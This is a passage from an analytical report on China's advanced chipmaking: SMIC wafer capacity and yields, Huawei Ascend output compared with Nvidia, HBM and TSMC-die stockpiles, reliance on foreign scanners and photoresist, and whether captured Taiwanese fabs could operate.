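| 0.20 | 26% | 45% | 11 | 32 |
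| 0.26 | 18% | 35% | 7 | 25 |
| 0.37 | 9% | 23% | 3–4 | 16 |

Huawei gains more from smaller dies when the process is worse. These figures are rough, since real defects tend to cluster and designers can sometimes switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. Both effects would leave SMIC with more usable dies than the formula predicts, but some of those dies would be lost in packaging.

TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* identified joining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes, at some loss of performance. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a GPU that first shipped in 2022. Its production totals imply that Huawei's 910C counts for about 0.8 of an H100 and its 950 for about 0.5. Even so, at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, Huawei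 gets about 16 H100-equivalents from a wafer of the weaker 950s, compared with about 8 from a wafer of 910Cs.

### How many wafers can China make?

Estimates of China's advanced wafer production differ by a factor of more than two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, and called this estimate conservative. Five months later, Nikkei's sources put the whole country's output at under 20,000 a month (republished by KrASIA as *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*). The sources said China aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and one mentioned a target of another 500,000 by 2030.

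Goldman's forecast implies an even lower figure for 2025, about 9,300 wafers a month. The bank expects supply to grow by 46% a year from then and reach 410,000 wafers a month in 2035.

| Estimate | What it counts | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei in KrASIA, February 2026 | National output of "relatively advanced" chips | Under 20,000; target of 100,000 in one to two years |
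| Goldman Sachs in Kim, August 2026 | National supply, 7 nm and below | About 9,300 in 2025 (implied); 410,000 in 2035 |

Part of the explanation is probably that capacity differs from output. Capacity is what a fab's machines could process if every line were complete and busy. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun told investors that the company had bought some key machines before the supporting equipment, and that these machines might not form production lines in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* took these to be advanced tools. They would count toward an estimate based on purchased machines but not one based on finished wafers.

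Yield could explain the rest. If SMIC processed 45,000 wafers a month and 23% of the dies worked, it would have about 10,000 wafers' worth of good dies. That is close to Goldman's implied figure, so Goldman may be counting only the dies that work. The figures are compatible if SMIC had machines for about 45,000 wafers a month, processed fewer than half that many and lost many of the dies. Nobody outside the company can be confident of that, because SMIC is secretive. One executive told Nikkei that the company doesn't explicitly describe any of its facilities as advanced.

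Growth now depends on other companies as well as SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, because the government told it to. Nikkei's sources said Huawei had given Hua Hong technical help. They also described two Huawei-linked companies in southern China. PengXinWei runs research and pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023, aims to make chips finer than 10 nanometres. In 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reports that Huawei's own fabs could together out-produce SMIC within a year, but Nikkei's account makes that look much too early.

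The targets also look ambitious compared with SMIC's own plans. Goldman assumes that SMIC will add monthly capacity for 30,000 to 50,000 advanced wafers each year from 2026 to 2031. Zhao expected the company to add about 40,000 in 2026 across all its processes, and Tom's Hardware thought much of that might go to older processes. To match Goldman's model, SMIC would have to devote nearly all its expansion to advanced chips or expand much faster.

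Chinese chip designers compete for a limited supply of wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called this supply a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Central and local governments help decide how much each company gets, according to Nikkei's sources, and Huawei receives the most, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Sugon, Moore Threads and MetaX.

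Phone chips and AI processors are made from the same limited supply of wafers. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, one wafer holds about 310 working Kirin phone processors or enough good dies for about 25 Ascend 950 AI processors. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense. The government could change that allocation quickly if it wanted more AI chips and accepted fewer phones.

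### From wafers to compute

A simple calculation gives an upper limit on Chinese AI chip production. It assumes that every advanced wafer in China goes to the Ascend 950, that Huawei has unlimited memory and that no chips fail in packaging. It counts each chip as half an H100.

| Wafers a month | Die yield | Chips a year | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 23% | 4 million | 2 million |
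| 20,000 | 45% | 8 million | 4 million |
| 60,000 | 23% | 12 million | 6 million |
| 60,000 | 45% | 23 million | 12 million |

The last row is consistent with the estimate by Patel and colleagues that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. Even with ideal assumptions, China's present technology would yield 12 million H100-equivalents, only about half of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

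Actual production is far below these limits. Epoch AI's figures for both companies are:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 18% |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million | 4% |

The share falls from 25% to 4% because the average Nvidia chip of 2026 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the average Ascend. Epoch AI's highest plausible figure for Huawei's share of compute is 6%. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic AI compute. Adding the other Chinese designers would bring China to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's output. The gap between the two countries is somewhat wider than this because other American companies also design AI chips.

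Memory seems to limit Huawei more than wafers do. About 1.07 million of its 2026 chips are Ascend 950s, which take around 2,800 wafers a month at a 45% yield, or 5,400 at 23%. Either figure is less than a tenth of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. If SMIC has only 20,000, the higher figure is over a quarter of them, which is a lot for one product line in a country with 15 AI chip designers. So wafers could easily be scarce for Cambricon or MetaX.

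The other 430,000 chips are 910Cs, for which Huawei could still use its stock of foreign parts. Half of the total, 750,000 chips, are 950PRs, a version of the 950 that Huawei appears to have designed around slower memory that China can make. Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and thought slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei seems to have reached a higher number by giving the chip a narrower job. The 950PR handles the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the user's prompt. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic but moves less data than writing the answer.

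H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic, but real performance also depends on other things, some of which favour Huawei. When a model is writing an answer, its speed often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The 950DT, the version Huawei designed for this stage, reads 4 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about half as much as a B300, which would make them equal in memory speed per dollar. The B300 would still do over three times as much arithmetic per dollar.

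Nvidia has an advantage in software. Leading AI companies have used its CUDA programming tools for years, whereas Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI therefore thinks the real gap is probably wider than the 4% figure suggests. More Chinese developers now use Ascend, and their complaints and fixes should improve CANN over time.

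### Huawei's plans to 2030

Huawei has published a schedule for releasing a new generation of its Ascend AI processors every year, and it plans to double performance in each of the next two generations. The figures below show performance in petaFLOPS (thousand trillion operations a second) for 4-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that speeds up AI models.

| Chip | Year | SMIC process | Peak 4-bit petaFLOPS |
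|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | N+3 | 2 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | N+3 | 4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | Probably N+4 | 8 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | Not known | Not published |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | Not known; first Ascend with stacked logic | Not published |

Nvidia's B300 already reaches 13.5 petaFLOPS, nearly seven times as much as Huawei's Ascend 950. Its successor, Rubin, reaches 35, so the gap grows to about 17.5 times in 2027, by Epoch AI's comparison. Huawei's Ascend 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 when it ships in late 2028, four years after the B200 did.

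SMIC can contribute little to the planned fourfold gain. Its N+4 process should raise density by about 20%, so Huawei needs a further gain of more than threefold from other sources. Epoch AI expects most of that to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Larger dies would reverse some of the yield improvement that Huawei got by shrinking them. Putting more dies in each package adds joints that can fail, and each failure wastes more working dies. The schedule therefore depends heavily on the companies that package the chips.

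Stacking would help with density, but it is much harder for an AI processor than for a phone chip. In Epoch AI's example, the yield is 70% for a phone die and 12% for a die near the size limit. If dies were stacked in pairs at those yields, about half of the phone pairs would have two good dies, compared with only around 1% of the large pairs. Testing dies before bonding them could avoid some of this waste. An Ascend also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and heat is harder to remove from a stack.

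Huawei's current system links 384 chips, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, will link up to 8,192. Together, those 8,192 chips would match the peak arithmetic speed of about 1,200 Nvidia B300 GPUs, or 17 racks of 72. Every GPU in an Nvidia rack can communicate with any other at full speed, but data moving between distant chips in the SuperPoD passes through several shared links, so performance depends on keeping heavy traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how well this works. A larger system also needs more power, optical links and repairs.

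Epoch AI doubts that any of this will close the gap with Nvidia by 2030. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. In a much more optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million in 2030. That is up to 20 times its 2026 output and might meet much of China's own needs, but it is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

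### What the 66% forecast measures

In August 2026, Goldman forecast that Chinese fabs would supply 410,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2035, or 66% of the 619,000 China would need. Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) reported this as a shortfall that narrows from 92% in 2025 to 34% in 2035. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reported it as 66% self-sufficiency.

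The result depends on supply growing 46% a year while demand grows 17%. If those rates were constant, self-sufficiency would be only about 22% in 2030. Goldman expects SMIC to add capacity fastest before 2031, so Goldman's own figure for 2030 is probably higher.

Yield matters about as much as new fabs. Goldman assumes SMIC will add between 260,000 and 380,000 wafers a month of capacity by 2035. If the 410,000 figure counts only working dies, converted to wafers, a 75% yield would require total capacity of about 547,000, and Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked fabs would have to provide a good part of it. If yield stayed at 50%, the same capacity would supply only 273,000, and self-sufficiency would be 44%.

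The 66% is easy to confuse with other measures of Chinese self-sufficiency, which give very different results for nearly the same period.

| What the figure measures | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers: domestic supply as a share of demand (Goldman Sachs) | 8% | 2025 |
| All chips: share of China's demand that domestic suppliers met (Goldman Sachs) | 14% | Estimated in 2025 |
| All chips: share of domestic supply from Chinese companies (Nikkei) | 33% | 2024 |
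| All chips: self-sufficiency by production volume (Goldman Sachs) | About 70% | June 2026 |

The 14% comes from The Korea Times (2026), which compared it with Beijing's goal of at least 70% by 2025. Depending on the measure, China either missed that goal badly or roughly met it a year late. The count by volume is probably so high because it gives a cheap power chip the same weight as an AI processor. The 33% comes from TrendForce (2026), which also reported that 13 industry executives had proposed a target of 80% within five years. For the 7-nanometre class, their plan calls only for building and testing production lines with all-Chinese equipment.

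Of these measures, the share of advanced wafers best reflects China's need for AI processors, but it leaves out performance. Because SMIC's process is much less dense than TSMC's, China could make two thirds of the advanced wafers it needs and still get much less than two thirds of the compute it would have if TSMC made them all.

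## Which parts of chipmaking does China still get from abroad?

China makes its own AI processors and ordinary memory, but mostly with foreign lithography machines and chemicals. Fabs are only beginning to test Chinese immersion scanners, and China's EUV prototype has not produced a working chip. Huawei also relied on stockpiled Korean memory and TSMC-made dies, and those stockpiles have probably almost run out. If all foreign supplies stopped, advanced production would probably last months rather than years. Photoresist, the light-sensitive film used in lithography, would most likely run out first. Few of these supplies come from Taiwan, so losing TSMC alone would not cut them off, though wartime sanctions could.

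### High-bandwidth memory

An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in memory, and the processor has to read them again for each word or word fragment the model writes. Suppose a chip holds 100 gigabytes of weights and serves one user. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes a second from HBM, could read them all 40 times a second. The 950PR, whose slower memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, could do so 16 times. More arithmetic power wouldn't speed up either chip, because the processor would already be waiting for data.

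Manufacturers have to add high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while packaging a chip, because its thousands of connections run through the interposer inside the package. A processor die designed for HBM is therefore useless until the memory arrives. For this reason, Patel and colleagues expected in 2025 that Huawei would have more Ascend dies than it could turn into chips.

By one estimate, Chinese companies had obtained 13 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly. It shipped 7 million in the month between when the United States announced new controls in December 2024 and when they took full effect.

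Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 45 million gigabytes of this stock left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes, and had used about 122 million by the end of 2025, including losses in packaging. Smuggled HBM probably saved enough of the stock for another 150,000 910Cs, though Epoch AI calls this speculative because it infers the smuggling from unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors. It expects Huawei to use up the stock in 2026.

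CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to replace imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that it was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that currently brings in most HBM revenue worldwide. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put CXMT's yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and reported that limited production would begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, while Samsung already sells the next generation, HBM4.

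The yield is low partly because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If a stack has eight layers and each fails independently, a 70% stack yield means about 96% of layers succeed, while a 25% yield means about 84% do. Raising that 84% to 90% would lift the stack yield from 25% to 43%, so CXMT's output could grow quickly once its process improves.

CXMT is going ahead despite the waste because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory. According to Reuters, HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised their AI chip prices by 20–50%.

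In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI's more recent estimate divides Huawei's 2026 production by type of memory:

| Memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese memory slower than HBM | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stock or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
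| HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to the forecast, but that number now looks high. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, so HBM from wafers started in November would reach customers in 2027. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cited industry insiders who thought CXMT was unlikely to mass-produce even HBM3 in 2026. Chinese HBM will therefore probably support few Ascends, as forecast, and may support fewer than forecast. Huawei's total is higher mainly because half of the chips use slower memory.

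China can make that slower memory in quantity. It probably resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones. CXMT began mass-producing the newest version, LPDDR6, in September, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026).

Chinese HBM should also become much less scarce by 2028. Epoch AI uses a projection that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of that year, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. On that projection, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei could get domestically, down from 73 times in 2026. CXMT still needs foreign machines to expand this much. Patel and colleagues reported that it had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy Japanese equipment for making the vertical connections through each stack.

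### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei got its stock of more than 2.9 million TSMC dies by hiding that it was the customer. In 2024 it bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, a company that Epoch AI describes as a shell.

On paper, the dies were enough for every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate shipments of 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B uses one processor die and a 910C uses two, so these chips needed about 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If packaging ruined a fifth of the dies, the requirement rises to between 2.5 and 2.8 million. SMIC also made Ascend dies in those years, and how many of the shipped chips used them is uncertain, but the shipments alone aren't evidence that China made any of the processors.

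Huawei's own projections had the same problem. Its figures for 2025 and 2026 included dies it already held, according to a press report republished by IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society. Treating those totals as Chinese output would therefore overstate SMIC's production.

Huawei probably has few of the TSMC dies left. Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by about June 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will have used up its foreign stocks by the end of the year. The Ascend 950 has a new, smaller die, so Huawei can't use the TSMC dies in it. This makes production of the 950 a much better measure of what SMIC can do.

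Huawei may still depend on TSMC for other parts of its AI systems. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that it was using shell companies to get network switches and data-centre processors from Taiwan, including one made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. That would save SMIC's wafers for AI chips but leave Huawei's systems exposed to a TSMC shutdown.

### Imported scanners

SMIC's 7-nanometre chips depend on lithography machines from ASML. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes those chips to deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines that China stockpiled before export restrictions took effect, rather than to advances in Chinese lithography. A supply-chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* said most Chinese production lines still used machines from ASML or its Japanese rival Nikon.

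China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 analysis by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The Dutch company ASML held 98.7% of the 2024 market for immersion scanners, a type of DUV machine, and Nikon held the rest. Chinese fabs can still buy one model capable of making 7-nanometre chips, the NXT:1980Di, if Dutch export rules allow the particular sale.

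China's share of ASML's net sales fell from 33% in 2025, according to Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, to around 16% in the first half of 2026, according to Potkin, a Reuters reporter. Part of the fall may reflect earlier stockpiling. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls about six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment.

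The machines also need regular adjustment and replacement parts. Without servicing, a scanner would keep running at first, but alignment errors would probably grow and breakdowns would last longer. SMIC would be especially vulnerable because quadruple patterning leaves little room for misalignment. A bill moving through the US Congress in mid-2026 would cut SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT off from ASML's sales and servicing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines*.

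### Chinese immersion scanners

Almost all the scanners in China's fleet are imported. Reports of Chinese-made scanners often don't distinguish between three stages of development. A prototype shows that the machine can work. A production tool prints wafers in a customer's fab every day, accurately enough to give good yields. A fleet has enough production tools, engineers and spare parts to keep whole fabs running.

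China's own immersion scanners are between the prototype and production stages. In July 2026, Potkin (2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had begun mass-producing them. The company has taken in teams from China's two main scanner developers, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and the Huawei-linked Yuliangsheng. It planned to build about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later, DIGITIMES reported in *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that fabs were starting to test them for 28-nanometre production.

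Five machines hardly amount to "mass production". *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares that number with ASML's 130 a year. If Aishengna built 20 a year, it would need nine years to build as many scanners as China imported between 2021 and 2024.

China's chipmaking machines also contain foreign parts. The Financial Times reported that the scanner Yuliangsheng helped develop uses projection lenses from Zeiss (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so it is unclear how the lenses got there. If they came from used ASML machines, China can build only as many scanners as it can find old lenses for. Some other critical parts come from Japan, according to Slashdot.

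Chinese fabs have avoided domestic scanners because ASML's machines give better yields and print more wafers, but domestic toolmakers need data from real production to improve. Huawei may help with this, as it is now investing in the suppliers and testing the Yuliangsheng machine on its own lines. SMIC is testing the machine too. Stanciuc quotes a Bernstein analyst who describes Huawei's role as project management.

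Forecasts for Chinese scanners differ mainly because they are about different milestones. The bank UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project suggests that fabs will use Chinese scanners for 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale in the mid-2030s.

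It bases this date on ASML's history. China's 28-nanometre prototype from 2025 seems roughly comparable to ASML's machines of 2007. From then, it took 8 years for ASML to ship the NXT:1980Di and 11 years for TSMC to begin commercial 7-nanometre production with immersion scanners. Adding those periods to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second method, which compares the development of China's whole industry with that of the global industry, gives 2032 to 2038.

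One company's history is weak evidence, and Chinese engineers have advantages that ASML's lacked. They know which designs worked, can take apart imported machines, have hired former ASML staff and receive generous state funding. Increasingly capable AI may also speed up their software development and simulations. But ASML already had world-leading suppliers such as Zeiss, and it worked closely with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. By 2030, a few fabs could plausibly be using Chinese scanners for less demanding layers while ASML machines still print the finest ones. That would free some imported scanners for advanced chips well before China could replace them.

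### The EUV prototype

China's EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) described a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory. The machine, which former ASML engineers completed in early 2025, fills nearly an entire factory floor. According to the AI Futures Project, it contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and others from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates are working to copy such parts.

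China's EUV machine can generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip by September 2026, according to TrendForce. The government wants working chips from it by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Later that month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90% of its parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put the source three to five years from mass production and identified power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. A weak source takes longer to expose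 each wafer, so the scanner finishes fewer wafers per hour.

A light source is only one part of a scanner. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho recalls that China caused a similar stir some years ago with a DUV machine that he has yet to hear of in mass production. He thinks China may make such announcements partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless.

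Even if China makes a working chip with its EUV prototype by 2030, it would still be years from having a fleet of EUV machines. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use its EUV scanners commercially until 2019. The AI Futures Project compares the Shenzhen prototype to those demonstration machines and expects large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s. UBS also thinks Chinese EUV tools are unlikely within a decade. Both forecasts could be wrong by several years, but SMIC will almost certainly have to rely on DUV until after 2030.

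### Other machines, materials and software

China has done better with the machines that etch, coat, clean and polish wafers. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese companies' share of the world market for both polishing and dry-etching machines rose by eight percentage points, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, TrendForce reported.

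Packaging uses many foreign machines, but China can still buy most of them. Epoch AI lists DISCO of Japan for grinding and cutting wafers, EV Group of Austria for bonding whole wafers together, and the Dutch company Besi for bonding individual dies. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year. Those customers may be expanding rapidly, stockpiling machines, or both. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a competing bonding machine in March 2026.

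Chinese-made tools also contain foreign parts. Patel and colleagues name VAT Group, a Swiss supplier of vacuum equipment, among the companies that American controls would not stop from selling to China. A fab with a high share of domestic machines can therefore still need imports to repair them.

Photoresist is probably China's weakest point. Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the resist for the two main kinds of DUV lithography, according to the AI Futures Project, and the main alternative is Japan. Building a better scanner would not solve this problem. Chinese companies are working on substitutes, and Tom's Hardware found patents from one of them, Skyverse, for chemicals similar to those of the Japanese supplier JSR. But turning patents into a product that a fab can rely on is difficult, because a small change in the resist can alter the width of every line on the chip. Lee notes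 that China is also a major net importer of raw materials such as the high-purity quartz used in chipmaking, which comes largely from the United States and Germany.

Design software is a less urgent problem. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chip executives have named American design tools, such as those from Synopsys, among the main things the country still has to replace. But a fab can keep making an existing chip without new software because the design files are already finished. Huawei has kept releasing new processors despite years of American restrictions.

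### How long would production last?

Companies don't publish their stocks of chemicals and parts, so most of the durations below are rough estimates. They assume that all foreign supply stops, including smuggling.

Photoresist generally degrades within about a year, so fabs can't store enough for a long embargo. The government could make the stock last longer by reserving it for AI processors, which use a small share of China's wafers, but only until it spoiled. Installed machines would keep working at first, and fabs could dismantle some scanners to repair others, so equipment failures alone would reduce output gradually over one to three years. But a fab needs every input at once, so advanced production would probably stop within a year unless Chinese companies found a usable replacement for Japanese resist.

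| Input | Status | Foreign suppliers | How long production could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign HBM | Stockpiled, some smuggled | Mainly South Korea | Stock probably gone by the end of 2026 (Epoch AI estimate) |
| Chinese HBM and slower memory | Domestic, using imported machines | Japan, Netherlands, United States | 1–3 years if materials last (rough estimate) |
| TSMC-made Ascend dies | Stockpiled | Taiwan | Probably gone by the end of 2026 (estimate) |
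| DUV scanners, parts and servicing | Imported; Chinese scanners in testing | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | 1–3 years, with falling output (rough estimate) |
| Etching, coating and polishing machines | Partly domestic | United States, Japan | Several years (rough estimate) |
| Packaging machines | Mostly imported | Japan, Austria, Netherlands | Several years (rough estimate) |
| Photoresist for DUV | Imported | Japan | 3–12 months (rough estimate) |
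| High-purity quartz | Largely imported | United States, Germany | Unknown; easier to store than photoresist |
| Design software | Imported, with some domestic tools | United States | No limit for existing chips; slower work on new ones |

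## Does making its own chips weaken China's motive to capture Taiwan's factories?

Yes, but that motive was probably weak already. TSMC's factories depend on foreign parts, chemicals and technicians, and foreign governments would probably withhold these after an invasion. China would have perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting the most advanced production lines working within two years. Even if the factories never restarted, it could still gain engineers, know-how and machines. Better Chinese toolmakers would improve the odds of a restart, but probably not by much before the 2030s.

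### Could captured fabs run?

Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War because whoever held the territory could use the oil. Pham and Scholten argue that chip factories are different because no country makes everything they need. They add that TSMC's factories would give China a reason to invade if they could produce advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone.

According to Tom's Hardware, Chen Ming-tong, head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told lawmakers in October 2022 that TSMC could not continue production without key components such as ASML's lithography equipment. He said China might get hold of "the golden hen", but it would lay no golden eggs. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, called captured factories "a hollow prize". It cited an industry study that found at least 50 bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, the vast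 majority in the United States or allied countries.

Some of these inputs would be much harder for China to replace than others.

| Input | Main source | Could China supply it after a conquest? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Imported fuel | Yes, once shipping resumed |
| Helium | North America, Qatar | Partly |
| Photoresist and other chemicals | Japan | Not for the most advanced processes |
| EUV parts and servicing | Netherlands, Germany | No |
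| Coating and inspection machines | United States | Partly, mainly for older processes |
| Process engineers | Taiwan | Only if they cooperated |
| Chip designs | TSMC's customers | Yes, after adapting Chinese designs |

Electricity would be a problem mainly during the war. Taiwan imports 97% of its energy and stores only about 11 days of liquefied natural gas, according to the Daily Herald, with perhaps a few more weeks' supply on ships. China could send fuel once the fighting stopped, but by then the fabs might have gone through uncontrolled shutdowns. Defense Priorities quotes a US congressional commission's warning that such shutdowns would damage equipment, which would take months or years to repair or replace.

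War in the Middle East disrupted helium shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Chip factories use helium for cooling and cleaning, and Taiwan's chipmakers were starting to run short by the third week, according to Tom's Hardware. But TrendForce cited a report that TSMC held more than two months' stock, and TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* found little direct effect on the industry after ten weeks. TSMC also recycles 80–90% of the helium it uses. It can evidently cope when one supplier of one material fails, but an invasion could cut off dozens of suppliers at once.

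Keeping the machines running would be a bigger obstacle. EUV scanners need regular servicing and updates from ASML, according to a Bloomberg story in the Bangkok Post. Yadav and Reason, in a study for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, suggest that TSMC's advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled staff. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (May 2023) argues that China couldn't even maintain the equipment it had captured without support from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Their machines deposit extremely thin layers of material and find defects a few nanometres across.

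Suppliers can withdraw quickly. In the same week as Chen's remarks, new American rules led those three companies to stop supplying advanced tools to Chinese customers and begin pulling their employees out of the memory maker YMTC. It is less reassuring for Taiwan that YMTC survived and SMIC went on to develop a denser process. But both had undamaged fabs and willing staff, and SMIC could still use ASML's servicing, while a captured TSMC might have none of these.

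China would find it hard to keep TSMC's staff after a takeover. In *After the Invasion*, Blanchette and McGregor (2026) describe a 2024 paper in which scholars at a Xiamen think tank urged Beijing to prepare for a takeover by setting up a shadow government for Taiwan. The scholars admitted that Taiwanese opposition to unification had deepened and that many Chinese officials lacked a basic understanding of the island. Blanchette and McGregor expect that under Chinese rule even business leaders would have to show loyalty to the Communist Party or risk losing their jobs or being jailed. Many engineers would probably stay because they couldn't leave or needed the salary, but restoring a damaged production line to a good yield would also require them to take initiative.

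Chip designs are less of a problem. TSMC has made Huawei processors on its 7- and 5-nanometre processes, so Huawei might be able to reuse those designs. Huawei would need new designs for TSMC's newer processes, and creating them would probably take a year or more.

All this assumes that foreign governments would keep up an embargo. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that countries could sustain them, because they would hurt everyone. This is the best reason to think the fabs might run again, since countries desperately short of chips would be tempted to send parts and chemicals in exchange for some of the output. But a fab that depended on this trade would be worth less to Beijing, because its suppliers could shut it down again.

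### Should Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs?

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. They therefore looked for ways to make even a successful invasion too damaging to China to be worthwhile. Their main proposal was that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. They cited a figure that China then made only 6% of the chips it used, so they expected the loss of TSMC's chips to paralyse China's high-tech industries during the war. They compared this to Sweden's threat during the Second World War to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded.

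Making Beijing believe the threat would be difficult, so McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that an invasion would trigger, along with public statements by Taiwan's leaders. They also wanted the United States and its allies to offer refuge to chip engineers and plan their evacuation.

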